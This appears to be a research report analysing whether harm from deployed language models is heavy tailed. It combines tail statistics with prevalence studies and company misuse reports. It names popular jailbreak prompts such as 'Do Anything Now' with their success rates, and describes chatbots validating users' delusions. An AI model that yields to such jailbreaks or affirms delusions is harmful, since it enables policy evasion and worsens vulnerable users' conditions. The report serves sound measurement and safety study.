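# Is harm from deployed language models thin or heavy tailed?

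## What does it mean for harm to be thin or heavy tailed?

People send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and nearly all of those exchanges do no harm. The harm from the rest ranges from an insulting paragraph to an emptied bank account, and people who study misuse worry about exchanges that could help someone kill. The tail of a distribution is the part that holds the largest values. If harm is thin-tailed, the worst cases are only moderately worse than the ordinary ones, and no single case adds much to a large total. If harm is heavy-tailed, one case can outweigh thousands of others, and an average calculated before that case occurs will be far too low.

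The terms "thin tailed" and "heavy tailed" describe the severity of harm, which is how much harm one harmful interaction does, in a stated unit such as dollars, people affected or deaths. An interaction is whatever an observer assigns harm to, such as a single message, a whole conversation, or the full run of an AI agent that works through a task on its own. Prevalence is the share of interactions (or of users) that show a given kind of harm. Total harm is the number of interactions multiplied by the prevalence and the average severity.

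### Height and wealth

Body height has a thin tail. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest and shortest men on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations are heavy tailed, since New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census and the smallest American town had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. Personal wealth is also heavy tailed.

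Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference with height, which is thin-tailed, and wealth, which is heavy-tailed. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, they are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall. If two randomly chosen people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000, so one person accounts for almost all of the total.

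The bell curve, which fits height well, has a thin tail. The chance that a value lies more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135, so the chance that two independent values both do is about 1.8 in a million. The chance that a single value lies more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. Two values that far above the average are therefore well over a thousand times likelier than one value twice as far above it. If fraud losses have a thin tail, a record month contains an unusually large number of thefts, or many that were a bit larger than normal, whereas if they have a heavy tail, it probably contains one enormous theft.

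### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

A tail is thin if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy if they become rare more slowly. The exponential distribution is the borderline case. If severity is exponentially distributed with an average of m, the chance that a harmful interaction's severity exceeds x is e^(−x/m). This chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by m. About one case in 22,000 exceeds ten times the average, and about one in 485 million exceeds twenty times.

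The exponential distribution marks the border because it makes two bad cases as likely as one case twice as bad. If harm per case is exponential with mean m, the chance that two independent cases both exceed x is e^(−x/m) squared, or e^(−2x/m), which is also the chance that one case exceeds 2x. The pair is more likely under any thinner tail, while the single case is more likely under the usual heavy-tailed distributions once x is large enough. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses the same logic to separate the two regimes, noting that under heavy tails an extreme sum has the same magnitude as its largest term.

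The power law, or Pareto distribution, is the standard heavy-tailed distribution. Above some minimum severity x_min, the chance of exceeding x is (x_min/x)^α, where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the severity always divides the chance by 2^α, whereas in an exponential each doubling divides it by more than the last. At α = 1.5, about one case in 164 exceeds ten times the average, and one in 465 exceeds twenty times the average, compared with one in 485 million for the exponential above.

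(Readers who go to the literature should check which exponent an author means. Newman uses the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one. The published 2.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans is a tail exponent of 1.09, and 2.30 for city populations is 1.30.)

The lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, sits between these two. It tends to arise where several factors multiply. For example, the loss from a scam is roughly the number of people it reaches, times the fraction who believe it, times what each of them has to lose. If all three vary, their product can vary a great deal. Strictly, every lognormal has a heavy tail, because its extremes eventually become rare more slowly than any exponential, but in practice the tail's weight depends on the spread. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes the lognormal as thin-tailed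 at low variance and close to very thick-tailed at high variance, and does not call anything short of a power law "really thick tailed".

The distribution of a real quantity can also have a different shape in the tail than in the bulk. Wealth has an exponential bulk and a power-law tail, and *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) links the change to different ways of accumulating money at the two scales. Misuse could easily be similar. A teenager testing a chatbot's limits and a criminal group running a business on it involve different processes, so ten thousand examples of the teenager would reveal little about the group. Estimating α from data takes care partly because the analyst first has to judge where the power law begins.

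### How much the worst cases hold

The top share is the part of all harm that the worst given fraction of interactions accounts for. For a pure power law with α above 1 it has a short formula, which Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive in two steps. First find the threshold that only a fraction p of cases exceeds, which is x_min × p^(−1/α). Then work out what part of the total lies above that threshold. The answer is

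top share = p^(1 − 1/α).

With p = 0.01 and α = 1.1, the exponent is 1/11 and the worst 1% account for about 66% of all harm. With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3 and they account for about 22%. Under an exponential distribution, the share is p × (1 + ln(1/p)), so the worst 1% account for about 6%. The 80/20 rule, in which the top fifth account for four fifths of the total, holds only when α ≈ 1.16.

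| Severity among harmful interactions | Share held by worst 1% | Share held by worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 2 | 37% | 4% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66% | 43% |

In the table, the worst 1% of cases account for a slightly smaller share of total harm under a power law with α = 3 than under an exponential, but the worst 0.01% account for a larger share. A modest share for the worst 1% therefore doesn't rule out a heavy tail, which is defined by the far extremes. The worst 1% also account for a larger share under the wider lognormal than under the power law with α = 1.5, so the size of the spread matters more than which family of curves fits best when judging whether a few cases dominate.

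When harm is heavy tailed, samples tend to understate the share that comes from the worst cases. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a power law with α = 1.1, where the worst 1% of cases account for 65.8% of the total. That share averaged 40.5% in samples of 1,000 cases, 58% in samples of a million, and only 61% in samples of 100 million. The samples fall short because part of the total comes from events so rare that most samples contain none of them. Taleb and Douady also prove that averaging the shares of several subsamples gives a lower figure, in expectation, than pooling the data first. If five AI companies each measured the concentration of harm in their own logs, the average of their results would tend to understate the concentration across all five.

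### When averages stop settling down

The average of a power law is x_min × α/(α − 1). It equals 3 times the minimum at α = 1.5, 11 times at α = 1.1 and 101 times at α = 1.01. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is already infinite when α is 2 or less.

With infinite variance, estimating an average takes more data. When the variance is finite, halving the error takes four times as many observations. It takes about eight times as many with α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many with α = 1.1, so in the second case hardly anybody could measure the average by averaging, although it exists. Most samples also underestimate the average, because they miss the few very large observations that pull it up. Under an 80/20 power law, about 92% of observations fall below the true average, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*.

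Any set of real losses has a finite average, even if the distribution they come from has an infinite one. Newman explains the infinite average by imagining the same measurement repeated many times. Each repetition gives a finite average, but these averages vary enormously, and one can't be used to predict the next. The brightness of solar flares, with a tail exponent of about 0.8, seems to behave this way.

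Harm is limited by the number of people and the amount of money on Earth, so its average is finite. But the average isn't very useful, because it depends mostly on the assumed size of the worst possible event, which an ordinary month of data can't check. If α = 0.8 and severity can't exceed a million times the minimum, the average is about 59 times the minimum. If the limit is a billion times the minimum, the average is about 248 times the minimum.

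### Rarity is a different claim

Harm can be concentrated in very few conversations even when its severity has no tail. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does harm, and every harmful conversation costs somebody exactly $100. Then 0.01% of conversations cause all of the harm, which is far more concentrated than 80/20, but every harmful conversation is equally bad.

Suppose again that 100 conversations in a million do harm and that the total is $10,000, but now 99 of them cost $10 each and one costs $9,010. As before, 0.01% of conversations cause all of the harm. If a monitor catches 99 of the 100 and misses one at random, the miss always costs $100 when severities are equal. When they are unequal, it costs $10 with 99% probability and $9,010 with 1% probability. The expected loss is $100 in both cases, but in the unequal case a company that checked its record after a few months would probably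 conclude that its misses cost almost nothing.

A few interactions can cause most of the harm just because harmful interactions are rare. A heavy tail describes how severity is distributed among the harmful interactions, so claiming one requires evidence about severity.

Criminologists have run into the same confusion, because rare crimes can look concentrated even when they fall at random. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, simulated populations in which everyone faced the same risk of crime. With an average of one crime per person per year, 37% of people suffer none, by chance. At low crime rates, the worst-hit 10% suffer all of the crime. Between 2007 and 2009, police registered 430 sexual offences in The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments. At most 3% of the segments could have had an offence, so "3% of streets account for all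 of it" would be true even if the offences had been randomly distributed. Prieto Curiel recommends comparing any measure of concentration with what chance alone would produce at the same crime rate.

Prieto Curiel also objects to dropping crime-free places before measuring, and likens it to declaring South Africa equal after looking only at its richest 10%. That objection is fair when the question is where crime falls. Severity is a narrower question, and measuring it means excluding harmless conversations, because they have no severity to measure. A severity figure alone leaves out how often harm happens, so it should be reported with the prevalence.

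Researchers also use the word "tail" to refer to rarity, which adds to the confusion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses it for harmful outputs that a model very rarely produces in response to a given query, regardless of how much damage they would do.

Harm can be heavy tailed and still come from many different cases. *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, a Center for Reducing Suffering essay on how to prioritise among future catastrophes, illustrates this with word counts. In a standard collection of American English, only 0.27% of the vocabulary makes up half of all the text, but that is still 135 words. For a large AI provider, the worst 1% of harmful conversations might be thousands of cases with little in common, and a defence built around one of them would miss the others.

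### The choice of unit

Whether harm looks thin or heavy tailed also depends on what the analyst counts as one case. In an invented example, criminals used an AI company's model in one month to write 10,000 fraudulent messages that each cost a victim $100, for a total of $1 million. Every harmful conversation produced four of these messages. Of the 200 accounts involved, 198 held ten harmful conversations each and two held 260 each. Ninety-nine of the accounts belonged to people working alone. The other 101, including the two busiest, belonged to a single criminal ring.

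| Unit | Harmful units | Typical harm | Worst case | Share held by worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | $100 | $100 | 1% |
| Conversation | 2,500 | $400 | $400 | 1% |
| Account | 200 | $4,000 | $104,000 | 21% |
| Criminal operation | 100 | $4,000 | $604,000 | 60% |

The loss is the same million dollars in every row. An analyst who measures harm per message would find no tail, while one who traces the ring would find that a single operation did most of the damage. Both would be correct, because they use different units.

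An insurer's total bill is the sum of a random number of claims, each of random size. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, give conditions under which a sufficiently heavy-tailed number of lighter-tailed claims produces a total with the same tail as the number of claims multiplied by the average claim. Earthquake insurance is one of their examples, because each house has a limited value but one earthquake can damage a great many houses. Similarly, each phishing message can do limited harm, but one phishing ring can send a great many messages.

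If harm is heavy tailed across single messages, it is also heavy tailed across conversations and accounts, because a total is at least as large as any of its parts. But harm can be heavy tailed across operations even when it is thin tailed across messages, so finding no heavy tail among messages is weak evidence about larger units.

Existing records of AI harm each use their own unit. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, files harm under numbered incidents, and one number may cover a single event or a series that journalists bundled into one story, according to Hoffmann (2025), *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, starts from clusters of news articles about the same event. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are probably recorded as a separate event, according to the OECD's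 *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so a scandal that unfolds over several weeks can be recorded as several events. The OECD's own definitions, in Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, do allow grouping, since an incident may be a "series of events" and small incidents may accumulate into a serious one.

The right unit depends on the purpose. A filter acts on messages, so the message is its natural unit, and for a ban it is the account. But if one large offender uses 101 accounts, a company that bans accounts one at a time will see 101 modest offenders unless someone links the accounts.

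### Potential harm, realised harm and uplift

The sums above assumed that the harm happened and that somebody knew its size. Most data about language models records only that a user asked for something dangerous or that a model supplied it. What happened afterwards is usually unknown.

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. They define an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" more broadly, for events that did or could have caused harm, so its definition would produce a higher count than the OECD's from the same set of events.

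The tails of realised and potential harm can differ enormously. Suppose that a certain kind of conversation has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, and that 1,000 such conversations take place each year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the realised toll is zero in about 999 years out of 1,000. A record of realised harm from those years would contain no such attack, and an analyst who fitted a curve to it could in good faith report a thin tail. A measure of potential harm would include the risk, but it depends on an estimated probability, and for events that have never happened the estimate may be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

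Uplift is the part of realised harm that would not have occurred without the model. If a fraudster steals $50,000 with a chatbot's assistance and would have stolen $40,000 with a search engine and a template, the realised harm is $50,000 and the uplift is $10,000. Hoffmann requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm before calling it AI harm. Measuring uplift also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, which nobody observes.

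Ranking cases by uplift instead of total harm can change their order completely. Suppose a skilled ransomware gang takes $5 million and used a model only to polish its ransom notes, so its uplift may be close to zero. A novice who takes $20,000 and could not have managed any of it alone has an uplift of $20,000. The gang is further out in the tail of harm, but the novice ranks higher by uplift.

In discussing biological and chemical weapons, the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS, warns that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". If the newly able actors are mostly petty fraudsters, lower barriers add many small harms and leave the far tail roughly where it was. If even one of them can now build a weapon that was previously out of reach, helping that one actor is enough to make a catastrophe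 possible.

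## How common are harmful conversations, and how are they spread across users?

Chat logs rarely show what happened after a conversation ended, so most published figures on harmful conversations measure how common those conversations are. The figures range from 0.01% to more than 10%, mainly because researchers counted different things in different places.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

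OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. It gives one figure for users active in a given week and another for messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
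| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, partly because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the condition is this rare.

By February 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If October's rates still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The February update has no new prevalence figures, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any since.

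These figures count people in difficulty, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. A user who mentions suicide and gets the number of a crisis line counts the same as one who gets encouragement. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it gave no absolute rate for ordinary traffic, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.35 million received a bad answer. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time. The other 9% can't be applied to the 1.35 million, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their high likelihood of going wrong.

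The table also allows a rough test of whether the signs cluster in particular users. For crime, Prieto Curiel advised comparing any concentration with what chance would produce. Suppose that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and that these messages fall on users at random. Someone who sends seven messages a week would then have a 0.07% chance of sending one of them, which matches OpenAI's figure for users without any clustering. If everyone sent 25 messages a week, chance would spread the signs across about 0.25% of users. OpenAI found less than a third of that, so each affected user would have to be sending three or four such messages on average. Because 0.01% is a rounded number, the weekly message count at which chance alone would explain OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from about five to fourteen. OpenAI didn't publish the average number of messages alongside these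 estimates, but it is probably well above seven, and some clustering would be expected because these conditions last for days or weeks. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used a stricter criterion for users than for messages.

### Psychosis in hospital records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed health records rather than chats, looking for patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose psychotic symptoms had emerged or worsened with chatbot use. According to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study, the team searched 578,058 records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read those records by hand. They judged that a chatbot had made symptoms worse in 28 of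 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%.

In 18 of the 28 patients, the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs they already held. In only three cases, it seemed to have triggered symptoms in someone who had none. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots in everyday ways. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports the suggestion that first-episode patients are especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates their beliefs. The difference is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence because the groups are so small.

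The hospital figure is about a fifth of OpenAI's 0.07%, even though it covers more than three years of psychiatric patients and OpenAI's covers one week of ordinary users. This is partly because OpenAI counted signs of illness, while the hospital team counted illness that they thought a chatbot had worsened. The hospital figure is also probably too low, because a search of medical records misses cases where the doctor never asked about chatbots or the person never saw a doctor.

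### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. They rated each conversation as a whole for three kinds of risk: that it could distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or hand the model decisions that depend on the user's own values.

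A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. These figures therefore exclude fraudsters and would-be attackers. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of risk. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a delusion counts as severe.

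Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

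The team also searched for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found it for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that did harm. They think both figures are probably lower bounds, since a user may follow bad advice and never return to the chat to report what happened.

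Risk varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it contributed fewer than four risky conversations per 1,000 overall.

The grades are only approximately reliable. Opus 4.5's grade was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement. A small number of such errors can considerably shift an estimate as low as 0.076%.

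User feedback would be a poor way to find these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Their share of the rated conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues could not track users across conversations because of privacy restrictions. A thousand severe conversations could therefore come from 1,000 people who had one each, or from 50 people who had 20 each. The 50 people could be much worse off, because some harm builds up over months of use.

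### Toxicity flags in public chat logs

Public collections of chat logs produce much higher percentages. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, in exchange for their logs. The team ran two toxicity classifiers on each message. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the team checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier was missing many toxic messages.

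The higher figure is a poor measure of harm, because 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. An adult who asks for an erotic story may be breaking a company's rules without hurting anybody.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older collection gathered in 2023 from websites where people try out and compare chatbots, shows how much the measured rate of harm depends on what gets flagged. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, audited its 777,453 English conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool and a list of word patterns for hostility and coercion aimed at the chatbot. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of user turns. The moderation tool alone flagged 3.65%, mostly for sexual content.

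Zeng and colleagues then narrowed the moderation flags to harassment and hate, which reduced the combined rate to 3.00%. After checking samples for false alarms, they estimated that users had mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of turns. They caution against applying any of these rates to ordinary products, because people visit such sites to test models. The target in most of these cases is also the chatbot, not a person. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied 500 highly toxic conversations from the same collection and concluded that users had mostly asked for the toxic content or provoked it.

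Newer logs have lower rates. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that users had shared through public links up to October 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Few people would publish a conversation that embarrasses or incriminates them, so the lower rate is not good evidence that people have become better behaved.

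Even the ranking of the five services depends on the classifier. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 3.1% of Claude's, whereas Detoxify, an open-source alternative, flagged 3.7% of Grok's and 6.4% of Claude's. (The Claude sample is small, with only 946 conversations.)

### Repeat users

You can't tell from a percentage of messages how many people wrote them. The best public evidence comes from WildChat, where Zhao and colleagues counted uses of seven popular jailbreaks. These are prompts that people copy from the internet to get round a model's restrictions. An attempt counted as successful if either classifier flagged the model's reply. The table lists their counts and adds two averages calculated from them, uses per user and successes per user.

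| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate | Successes per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% | 11.4 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% | 0.7 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% | 3.9 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% | 4.4 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% | 1.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% | 4.3 |

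The "Do Anything Now" jailbreak had more than twice as many users as the Narotica jailbreak, but its users got only about 370 flagged replies, while Narotica's got about 2,400. People probably kept using Narotica because it worked. Ranking the two jailbreaks by how many people tried them would have wrongly put "Do Anything Now" first.

Jailbreak use is concentrated in far fewer users than chance would produce. The table lists 9,845 uses. If these had been spread at random across WildChat's 204,736 users, about 9,600 people would have had at least one. At most 1,297 did, and fewer if some people tried several prompts. Part of the difference may come from heavy users, who would appear more often in a count of any kind of use.

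The averages don't show how unevenly use was spread within each group. The 211 Narotica users might each have used the prompt 18 or 19 times, or 210 of them might have used it once and one might have used it 3,693 times. The "users" are also internet addresses, not people. Counting someone who switches addresses as several users hides concentration, and counting an office or university that shares one address as a single user exaggerates it.

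Copied prompts also make harmful conversations harder to count. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged turns repeated an earlier flagged turn word for word. The 6,403 turns they flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts. A hundred identical prompts might come from a hundred people who read the same forum post, or from one person with a script. Scripts are common enough to affect the count. When Schneider and colleagues removed prompts that looked automated or appeared too often, 295,000 of the 777,000 English conversations remained.

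There seems to be no published estimate of how concentrated harmful use is among human users, such as the share of flagged messages written by the worst 1%. Researchers could estimate this from WildChat, whose public release includes hashed IP addresses that let them link conversations from the same user. Until they do, claims that a few people cause most of the harm in chatbot conversations rest on analogy and on averages like those in the table.

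Abusive users are also concentrated on particular models. Among 24 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the moderation tool flagged a user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of the variation appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Rates for first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, while rates for messages that followed a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. The models with the highest rates had mostly attracted abusive users rather than provoked them. A company's rate of flagged conversations could therefore jump because one online community discovered its product, even if the model had not changed.

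### Two social networks of AI agents

Researchers have studied how concentrated harmful posts are among accounts on two social networks made up entirely of AI agents, and their conclusions seem contradictory. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai. They found that 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post and that most toxic posts came from agents who had written a moderate number of them. They describe toxicity as "rather dispersed" and note that earlier research found a similar pattern on human networks.

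In *FORM WITHOUT FUNCTION*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments from the social network Moltbook and classed 688,418 of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of those.

Much of that concentration comes from volume. The counts for each account imply that the ten wrote about 11% of everything in the labelled set, so they would have produced about 11% of the harmful content even if they had posted it at an average rate. About half of what they wrote was harmful, compared with about a quarter for everyone else. The account with the most harmful items posted near-identical text on an enormous scale, and only 35% of its items were harmful. A limit on how much any account could post would have reduced the ten accounts' share of the harmful content without the platform having to check messages for harm.

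Both findings could be true of the same network. On Moltbook, the top ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the harmful items, and the other 30,518 wrote 79.5%. If the number of harmful items per account followed a pure power law, the top ten's share would imply a tail exponent of about 1.25, and accounts with less than 100 times the minimum number of harmful items would produce about two thirds of the total. A researcher who grouped accounts by their number of harmful items, as Hashemi and Macy did, could then correctly report that most of the harm came from ordinary offenders, even though ten accounts wrote a fifth of the harmful items. Hashemi and Macy don't report what share came from the top accounts, so the two findings can't be compared directly.

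The two teams also measured different things. Hashemi and Macy used Google's Perspective tool, which scores abusive language. The Moltbook labels also cover scams, leaks of private information and manipulative rhetoric, and spammers can mass-produce these more easily than quarrels.

Counting toxic posts also ignores how many others see them. On Chirper.ai, about 80% of the agents that had posted something toxic got slightly more engagement (views, likes and comments) on their other posts than on their toxic ones. The remaining 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts. If harm grows with audience size, it could be much more concentrated than the toxic posts are.

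Neither network is a good model of people talking to a chatbot. Agents don't get tired or bored, and one person can run many of them. Six of Moltbook's ten worst accounts had harmful shares between 63.5% and 65.4%, close enough to suggest that some may share an operator. If they do, harm is more concentrated by operator than by account.

### The severity of flagged conversations

The prevalence data show that serious warning signs are rare in ordinary use, that they are many times more common in some topics than in others, and that at least some kinds of misuse are concentrated among repeat users. The data can't show whether severity is thin or heavy tailed, because each flagged conversation counts once, whether it contains an insult or ends in a death.

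Toxicity classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and Schneider and colleagues describe the distribution of these scores as heavy-tailed because most are close to 0 and a considerable number are close to 1. They use the term in a different sense from this report, since a score that can't exceed 1 has no far extremes. The scores also measure the classifier's confidence rather than damage, so a message that scores 0.9 may do no more harm than one that scores 0.3.

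The four grades that Sharma and colleagues used come closer to a measure of severity, but the top grade, "severe", has no upper limit. If a chatbot agreed with a man that his neighbours were spying on him, the conversation would be graded "severe" whether he forgot about it by morning or went next door with a knife. If severity is heavy tailed, almost all of the tail is inside that one grade, where every case counts equally. Their figure of 76,000 severe conversations a day would be the same if ten of them led to a death as if none did.

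The flagged conversations may not include the worst cases. A polite request to draft an invoice in a supplier's name contains no toxic language, even if the user plans to steal a company's payroll with the invoice. Zeng and colleagues found that a content classifier tends to miss even open attempts to override a model's rules, since these needn't contain anything offensive. The Claude.ai study, the most careful of the large surveys, removed users with evident malicious intent before grading began.

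## What do company reports on malicious use show about the worst cases?

AI companies' threat reports cover the malicious users whom the Claude.ai survey left out. The reports sometimes include figures on what happened outside the chat, such as how many organisations lost data or how many people a fraud reached. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains many such figures. It describes operations that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, frauds, propaganda campaigns and surveillance projects.

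### The damage in six operations

Six of the operations have outcomes clear enough to set side by side.

| Operation | Organisations affected | Records or people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking extortionist | At least 2 | About 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, priced at $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
| Network of fake dating apps | None reported | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
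| Lone political hacker attacking European parties and media | At least 14 | About 140,000 records from one breach |
| Espionage linked to the Russian state | At least 8 lost email | Over 300,000 identity records and registry data on over 500,000 companies, from one agency |
| Data thieves linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200 in one breach, thousands in another | Millions of payment card records from a third breach |
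| Surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service | None reported | About 25 million SIM cards monitored |

The counts of people or records range from 25,000 to 25 million, a factor of 1,000. The number of organisations varies about as widely, from at least two to thousands. The ShinyHunters affiliates also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. That case might belong with the largest ones, near the bottom of the table, but Anthropic doesn't say that the affiliates copied any of the records.

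These figures measure the size of an operation better than they measure harm. Someone who bought in-app coins to flirt with a chatbot has lost some money and may be embarrassed. The owner of a Malian SIM card may never notice the surveillance, or may be a journalist whom the security services detain because of it. Anthropic gives no figure for the victims' losses in any of the six cases, and the only sum of money in the table is the amount the extortionist sought.

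The two largest operations reached so many people because one point of access led to many victims, much as one earthquake leads to many insurance claims. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into companies that supply software to other businesses, then took those businesses' data too. In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model in place of an engineering team to build a platform covering all three national mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform runs on local computers with other models, so the ban didn't affect it and its harm may still be growing.

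Most of the propaganda campaigns seem to have reached few people. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. It put one case in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The amount of content was a poor guide to its reach. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but it drew few real readers and was rated Category Two. The Category Four case was an operation whose scripts were broadcast every day by a radio station in the Central African Republic.

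### 151 million exchanges

The largest operation by number of exchanges was a case of illicit distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is standard when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic attributes covert campaigns to seven Chinese AI labs and gives exchange counts for five. The last column below divides each count by the number of days it covers, treating May to July as 92 days.

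| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

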